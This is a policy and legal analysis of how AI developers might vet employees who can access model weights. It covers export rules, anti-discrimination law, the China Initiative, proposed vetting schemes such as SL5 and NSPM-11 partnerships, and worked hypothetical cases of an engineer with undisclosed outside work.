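Almost at once, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality. A lab that knew which employees were foreign persons could have obeyed the order without guessing. But managers could misuse a list of those employees when choosing people for projects, so the lab should keep it with the export-compliance staff.

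Just Security cites a report in The Information that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from the most advanced models, but left the idea out of a June executive order because industry objected. Officials could revive the idea, and the June settlement covered only Anthropic's two models.

### The November rule on chips and model weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to *B-337935*, a legal opinion from the GAO, Congress's audit office. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

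The Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew the rule on November 19, 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mainly about advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. It also removes 4E091, the export category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. None of the new rule's main changes concerns foreign employees at US labs. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so parts of it may still change.

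A lab that keeps a foreign employee away from model weights can therefore no longer cite an export category specific to them. Other controlled technology in the same project may still require a licence. The June letter also showed that the government can impose a requirement on one company without writing a general rule, which makes it hard for a lab to promise a foreign researcher that she will keep her access.

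### Employers that used export law as a reason to hire only citizens

Some employers have tried to avoid the complications of export law by hiring only Americans. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) warns against this. The export rules contain no hiring requirements, and they do not count every non-citizen as a foreign person. An employer may check whether someone is a foreign person, but should do so only if the job involves controlled items, and should keep the check separate from the form used to verify a new employee's right to work.

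The department has pursued several companies over such mistakes:

- **Clifford Chance**, a law firm, paid $132,000 in 2018 after it kept foreigners and Americans with a second citizenship off a project involving arms data.
- **Honda Aircraft** paid $44,626 in 2019 over job advertisements that wrongly restricted applicants by citizenship.
- **General Motors** settled in April 2023 and paid $365,000. It had made permanent residents show a foreign passport as a condition of employment, a practice that the settlement required it to end, according to the National Law Review.

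Hogan Lovells' *U.S. export controls compliance while avoiding immigration-related discrimination* notes that the department published the first version of its guidance on the day it announced the General Motors case. The penalties were small for companies of this size. A lab would probably worry more about the publicity and the researchers who might not apply.

In a larger case, the department sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying, had refused to hire them, and had wrongly claimed that export law required this. SpaceX denied the allegations and challenged the constitutionality of the proceedings. The department dropped the case in February 2025, before any ruling on whether SpaceX had discriminated. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, was then an adviser to President Trump.

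According to JD Supra's *Anti-Discrimination Concerns in Light of U.S. Export Control Compliance Requirements*, the department objects even to policies of hiring only "U.S. persons", meaning anyone who is not a foreign person. It expects companies to control access to the technology instead. This takes more work than restricting hiring, but a lab already needs to control access to its weights to prevent theft by Americans.

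### The China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative is an example of how investigations of foreign ties can go wrong. The department began the programme in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and related crimes that it linked to the Chinese government. Many of the later cases were about scientists who had not told universities or funding agencies about posts and grants in China.

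*The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021), by Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review, identified 77 cases under the programme, with about 150 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted by then. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that prosecutors later used against Linwei Ding.

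That last figure makes the programme look weaker than it was, because some cases were still pending and some defendants were abroad, where US officials could not arrest them. The cases against academics are better evidence of error. Prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, a year after his arrest, when it turned out that the funding agency had not required him to disclose the ties in question. The trial of Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, ended with a deadlocked jury, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021.

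Scientists who were never charged also reacted. In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, so the first two figures could be too high.

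According to a Stanford summary of this research, departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75 percent after the programme began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and China's recruitment must account for some of the increase. Even so, when a security programme helps to send experienced scientists to the rival country, its managers should count that as a harm.

Defenders of the programme reply that the threat was real and that the Chinese government often seeks recruits with ties to China. Andrew Lelling, then the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts, argued in 2020 that if France were targeting American technology, investigators would look at French people. His office also convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, who had lied about his part in a Chinese talent programme and the money it paid him.

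Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general who ended the programme in February 2022, believed that the prosecutors had acted on genuine security concerns. But he thought that grouping the cases under the name of one country had created a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

Prosecutors accused Chen of hiding things he had no duty to mention, and a lab that requires employees to disclose outside work could make the same mistake. The requirement is fair only if employees can tell what they have to report. The lab should also check the answers of its American-born staff as carefully as anyone else's, because if it looks for omissions only among its Chinese employees, it will miss those made by others.

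### One refusal for two different reasons

Suppose an engineer at a large California lab was born in Chengdu and has been a US permanent resident for three years. He asks for permission to copy model weights, and the security team refuses.

In the first version, the security team tells him that the lab does not give this permission to people born in China. He has a strong claim under Title VII. The lab cannot use the security exception, because no government programme covers his position. It cannot rely on export law, because a permanent resident is not a foreign person. He does not need the immigration law on citizenship, which would not help him because the lab has neither refused to hire him nor dismissed him. He could ask a court to order the lab to reconsider and to award him damages of up to $300,000, the Title VII limit for the largest employers. A related claim for race discrimination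 under section 1981 would have no such limit.

In the second version, the lab requires applicants for the permission to declare paid work for other AI companies. The engineer declares none. A routine check then finds that a start-up in Shanghai has been paying him $4,000 a month for advice on training models. When the security team asks, he admits he hid the work because he expected the lab to object.

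The lab can refuse the engineer for hiding a job. His birthplace played no part in the decision, and the lab would refuse an American colleague who had hidden a job with a start-up in San Francisco. The engineer could still sue, claiming that the hidden job was a pretext for discrimination. His lawyer would ask how the lab had treated other people who gave false answers. If the lab had forgiven two Americans, or had searched company registers only for employees with Chinese names, it could lose even though he had lied.

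If the engineer were a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the lab would also have to check whether the project involved technology that required an export licence. If the government sent the lab a letter like the one Anthropic received, the lab would immediately have to refuse both him and a Canadian colleague on a similar visa, even if it had no reason to suspect either of them.

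## How an AI developer could run such a system, alone or with government help

The engineer with the hidden job could still win in court if the lab had forgiven other people for the same thing. Treating people consistently requires a standing system, with a disclosure form, investigators, people who decide cases and someone who can overrule them. The leading labs already have investigators and some form of vetting. They could build the rest themselves or ask the government for help. Government help would give them better information but also give officials some influence over who works on their models.

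### What labs are known to do

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. The company wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could put pressure on employees after they joined. Guideline B covers that kind of pressure, but Guidelines A, B and C are little help against a false identity, because an applicant who invents a name can also invent a family background with no foreign ties.

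Anthropic and OpenAI recruit people with intelligence experience. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports workforce data showing that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sits on its board. Such people know how a clearance investigation works, but they lost access to the government's files when they changed jobs.

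Job advertisements give some idea of the daily work. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* lists duties including following up automated alerts, analysing logs, interviewing employees and helping to develop "insider risk indicators". OpenAI wanted its senior investigator to hold a US security clearance, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026).

Huxiu also reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers on October 1 after an inquiry into a leak. The security team had looked at the researchers' personal phones and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with someone outside the company. All three denied leaking anything. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, but an outsider cannot tell who is right.

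Neither company has published the criteria it uses to decide who may handle model weights. Outsiders do not know whether any lab has written such criteria down, how many people the labs have refused, whether those people get reasons, or who hears their appeals. Labs have a fair reason to keep secret which behaviour triggers an alert, since a spy who knew could avoid it. That reason does not apply to the criteria, and even the government publishes its own.

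### Matching the checks to the access

In July 2026 Just Security published a proposal by Khawam and Schnabel that would give labs three levels of vetting:

- **Most employees:** a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people and organisations
- **Those who query unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests:** a review of their contacts with risky countries, adapted from the arms-export rules
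- **The few who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards:** criteria adapted from SEAD 4, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting

For the top level, the proposal mentions foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, but not allegiance. Leaving out allegiance is probably wise, because that test fits a foreign workforce badly.

Keeping the strictest test for a few people also reduces the number of false alarms. Suppose 40 of a lab's 2,000 employees can move the model weights. A test that wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people would flag about 100 if the lab gave it to everyone, but only about two if the lab gave it to those 40, and the security team could investigate two people properly.

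The middle level may be harder to keep small. Researchers at a lab often use unreleased models routinely, so the contacts review could cover most of the research staff, including everyone who regularly calls a parent in China. A lab could limit the review to people who use models without the usual safeguards. Khawam and Schnabel wrote mainly about foreign employees, but a lab should also apply the top level to Americans. Chenguang Gong, who stole missile-detection technology, was a US citizen.

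The vetting would be part of a technology control plan, which sets out written procedures for keeping controlled technology away from people who may not lawfully receive it. Defence contractors, chipmakers, aircraft manufacturers and universities have used such plans for decades. The Commerce Department looks for plans that cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

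Suppose an engineer on a work visa joins a project that includes some controlled source code. Under the plan, the company works out which files it would need a licence to share with him. It blocks his account from those files, keeps his badge from opening the room where colleagues discuss them, and trains those colleagues on what they may not tell him. Later it checks whether these restrictions worked. He can do the rest of his job in the meantime. If the company applies for a licence, the government can make the plan a condition of approval.

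A control plan therefore provides much of its protection without anyone judging the engineer's character. After the arrest at OpenAI, researchers also called for tighter limits on what employees can access, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). But a plan written only to satisfy export law would not cover American citizens and permanent residents, who need no licence.

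### The SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter scheme in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft by a non-profit task force. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the top of a scale that RAND published in 2024. Security at this level is meant to withstand a leading intelligence service's operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that recent assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic below Level 3.

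Under the draft, a lab assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels and reviews them each year. The employee's obligations grow with the level:

- **Levels 1 and 2:** a non-disclosure agreement and consent to monitoring
- **Level 3:** reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs
- **Level 4:** giving notice of travel, and accepting that critical operations need two people's approval
- **Level 5:** special rules for people who look after the weights, and restrictions after they leave

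At Levels 4 and 5 the lab also interviews the employee and her references. Only people at Level 5 may enter the most secure rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. The lab screens everyone again every 13 to 18 months, with people at the highest levels screened most often. The government repeats its screening every five years, but it also has automated checks.

Khawam and Schnabel would ask little of most staff, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want employees at every level to complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's questionnaire. Even the government lets applicants for lower-risk positions fill in fewer sections, according to Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues in *The Personnel Vetting Process*. Unless a lab shortened the form for its lower levels, it would hold the private histories of cooks and recruiters who never work with the weights. Those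 files would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service looking for someone to blackmail.

The restrictions after employment would also be hard to impose in California, where most noncompete agreements are unenforceable. A lab there could ask former staff to report suspicious approaches, but it could not keep them from joining a rival.

The draft leaves the criteria for judging people's answers to a separate document. Thiergart and colleagues describe the scheme as the closest thing to a government clearance that private companies can feasibly build, but they doubt it would be enough against the intelligence services they have in mind. They say the government might help through classified contracts, shared information and new legal authority.

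### Four ways to divide the work

A lab could run the whole system alone or give parts of it to the government.

| Arrangement | Who investigates | Who decides on access | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company only | The lab and the firms it hires | The lab | A panel or board committee, if the lab sets one up |
| Government advice | The lab, while agencies check their own files | The lab, after hearing the advice | The lab, which cannot overrule the advice itself |
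| Formal clearances | Usually the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | The sponsoring agency | It varies by agency; DOHA for many contractors' employees |
| A law like the one for nuclear plants | The lab, with criminal records from the FBI | The lab, under federal rules | An impartial reviewer inside the lab, as the rules require |

A scheme run by the company alone is the quickest to start and can cover foreign employees from the first day. Its weaknesses are that the company cannot see intelligence files and judges its own cases.

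### Government advice under NSPM-11

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", along with sharing intelligence about threats, joint security exercises and better protection for data centres.

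The 120 days ended on October 3. By early December no agency appeared to have said publicly whether any partnership included vetting, or which companies were involved. The memorandum doesn't require an announcement, so an arrangement could exist without most of a lab's employees knowing. Such discretion has a precedent. An NSA official discussed the agency's part in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models without saying which companies had joined, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

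Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could help vet people who are about to get access to a lab's model weights. The lab would send the government each person's name. Officials would check government files and send back a recommendation, but not the evidence behind it. This would address the complaint that California law lets candidates read counterintelligence reports about themselves, because the lab would have no report to give them.

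It would also leave the lab unable to check the advice. If officials had confused the candidate with someone of the same name, neither she nor the lab could point out the mistake. If she sued for discrimination, the lab would have trouble explaining its decision. Title VII's security exception would probably not protect it, because the lab would be free to ignore the recommendation. The memorandum gives her no right she could enforce against the government.

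Officials could sometimes give the lab a question to ask the candidate rather than a recommendation about her. For example, they could tell the lab to ask about a consultant she met in Singapore. The lab could then hear her answer, look at her records and reach a decision it could defend. This wouldn't work when the question would reveal how the government got its information.

### Formal clearances for a few people

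A lab could also have its most trusted staff go through the ordinary clearance process. An adjudicator with no stake in the lab's deadlines and with access to government records would then decide whether to clear each person.

The weights of a commercial model are not classified, so a lab that wanted security clearances for its staff would first have to take on classified work or persuade the government to treat some of the lab's own work as classified. Even then, a clearance would not determine who may copy the commercial model.

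The citizenship rule is a bigger obstacle. If a lab let only people with clearances handle its weights, it would exclude nearly all its foreign researchers. A clearance could count as good evidence in someone's favour, as long as colleagues who cannot get one had another way to qualify.

### The nuclear power plant model

Private companies run most American nuclear power plants and decide which workers may enter protected areas without an escort. They must make these decisions under sections 73.56 and 73.57 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

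The company must confirm the worker's identity and check her past jobs, credit history and reputation. It also arranges a psychological assessment and trains staff to notice and report worrying behaviour. It sends her fingerprints to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which gets her criminal record from the FBI. The company then decides whether there is "high assurance" that she is trustworthy and reliable, which includes being unlikely to sabotage the plant.

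If the company refuses someone access to the protected areas, it must tell them why, let them add information and give them an impartial review by managers who were not involved in the decision. They stay out of those areas in the meantime. They can also correct mistakes in their FBI record before the company makes a final decision, and the company may not use that record to discriminate by national origin or to infringe their First Amendment rights.

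A similar law for AI developers would solve several problems that a lab cannot solve alone. Employees would have a right to know the reasons for a decision and to have it reviewed, and no chief executive could cancel that right. Because a federal statute would require the vetting, the lab could probably rely on Title VII's security exception when someone failed the vetting. The nuclear rules also provide for companies to share information about access decisions, so a worker refused by one plant cannot simply apply to the next.

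The nuclear rules are mainly about reliability and sabotage. They contain nothing like Guideline B's test of relatives abroad, though screening for foreign ties is where AI labs most want help. The FBI criminal record check is useful against violent or dishonest applicants, but an engineer with a secret foreign backer usually has no criminal record. Foreign workers can qualify under the rules, which would suit AI developers, but Congress would have to add any counterintelligence check.

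It would also have to decide which companies and jobs the law covered, and which agency would inspect them. A plant's protected areas are fenced and stay in place for decades, but a lab may move its weights to a new data centre within months, so a law that listed particular rooms or systems would soon be out of date. A law that covered anyone able to copy or alter a model above a certain capability would last longer, though officials would have to keep revising the threshold.

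### When the lab and the government are in dispute

The strongest reason for a lab to refuse government help with vetting is that it might give officials power over the lab's staff. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 makes this easy to imagine. The company refused to drop two contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, describes how the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

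In June, while Anthropic was contesting the export order on its newest models, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth boasted online that his department had thrown the company out of its building "forever", according to Fortune (2026). The tension seemed to ease later in the year, when Anthropic began hiring people to sell to national-security agencies, Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect.

Suppose the Pentagon had been advising Anthropic on access for 40 employees during that dispute. Without having to give a reason, an official could have taken months to answer, or advised against giving access to the researchers who had spoken out most strongly against autonomous weapons. There is no public sign that anyone has tried this, but only a year before the dispute, the president had revoked the clearances of lawyers and politicians he disliked.

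A lab might also find it hard to refuse government help. The memorandum that offers help with vetting also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) raises the question of whether joining the memorandum's separate reserve of private AI experts could become an expectation of doing business. Tech Policy Press argues that the voluntary testing of models has had no legal basis and has rested only on government pressure and the labs' likely calculation that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

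A lab may reject the government's advice, but if the researcher later stole the weights, people would ask why the lab had ignored a warning. Supporters of government help can point out that the government already has stronger powers, such as the June order, which cut off all of Anthropic's foreign staff in a day. But the company could publicize that order and argue against it, while few people would ever hear about a quiet recommendation to keep one researcher off a project.

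The Constitution offers some protection. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech. A researcher who lost access because of her opinions could use that ruling against the government, but she would first have to find out about the government's recommendation and prove that it was a threat.

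Foreign employees could also object that a lab asking intelligence agencies for advice would have to give those agencies their names and probably some details of their families and work. Many Chinese-born scientists remember the China Initiative, and some might leave. The lab could ask for their consent, but a researcher who will lose a project if she says no is not entirely free to refuse.

The best reply to her is that the alternative may be worse, because officials who know nothing about a lab's foreign staff may exclude all of them, as the June order briefly did. Khawam and Schnabel argue that help with vetting would make it easier for foreign researchers to stay on advanced work. If the government had already checked a Chinese researcher and found no concern, it would have less reason to bar her along with everyone else.

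A lab that accepted government help could reduce the risks through the terms of the agreement. The memorandum names several agencies, so the lab could choose one with which it has no contract dispute. It could submit names only for people at the top level, and treat silence after 30 days as no objection. A named official should make each adverse recommendation, and the agency should report the number of these to Congress every year. Someone outside both organisations could then at least see an unusual rise during a contract dispute.

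### One consultancy, from the form to the appeal

A hypothetical engineer in San Francisco shows how a company-only scheme might deal with a foreign tie. He was born in Ohio, has no relatives abroad and is one of the 40 people who can copy his lab's model weights. Every January, all 40 sign a form listing any paid or unpaid work for a foreign or domestic government or a government-controlled company, and he writes "none" on his.

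In March the security team does its yearly search of public sources on all 40. It finds his photograph among the "expert advisers" on the website of a consultancy in Abu Dhabi. A company register shows that a state investment fund owns 60 percent of the consultancy.

That afternoon, the team suspends his permission to copy weights and tells him in writing that it has a question about outside work. He keeps his pay and can still run experiments. Two days later, an investigator begins the interview by asking, without mentioning the website, whether he has worked for anyone else in the past two years. This gives him a chance to correct the form before anyone confronts him with the evidence.

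He says he has given the consultancy four video talks, at $1,500 each, about how companies organise large training runs. He thought it was privately owned and never asked. He hands over his invoices and slides. The lab's logs show no unusual downloads before the talks, but one slide gives the share of its training runs that fail, which the lab has never published.

The file goes to a panel of three people, two of them from outside the security team and none from his own department. The panel does not see where he was born, because it has no bearing on the case. It considers the missing entry on the form and the confidential figure on the slide as separate concerns.

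The panel accepts that he made a careless mistake on the form. He answered the open question fully, and the consultancy's website didn't mention the state fund. The slide is more serious because he is an experienced engineer, he chose to include the figure, and he did it six months ago. In his favour, it was one number, he was paid for the talk rather than for the secret, and he has agreed to stop. The panel is less sure whether he could be pressured, since the consultancy has recordings of the talks and could threaten to tell his employer. But his employer now knows, so that threat is much weaker.

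The panel bars him from copying weights for 12 months, requires him to end the consultancy, and gives him a page of reasons. The head of research asks for a waiver because a large training run is due to start in May. The panel refuses because a colleague can make the copies for him, which would take a few hours a week.

He appeals to a member of the board's security committee, who can overrule the panel. He points out that another engineer, who had failed to report advising a San Francisco start-up, lost the same permission for only three months. The committee member reads both files. The cases differ because the other engineer had revealed nothing confidential, but the committee member can find no reason for a penalty four times as long. She reduces the period to six months and has the form changed to tell employees to ask the security team if they do not know who owns a client.

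The lab still does not know whether the consultancy passed the recordings to anyone. It reports the matter to the FBI, which may already have a file on the consultancy but has no duty to share it.
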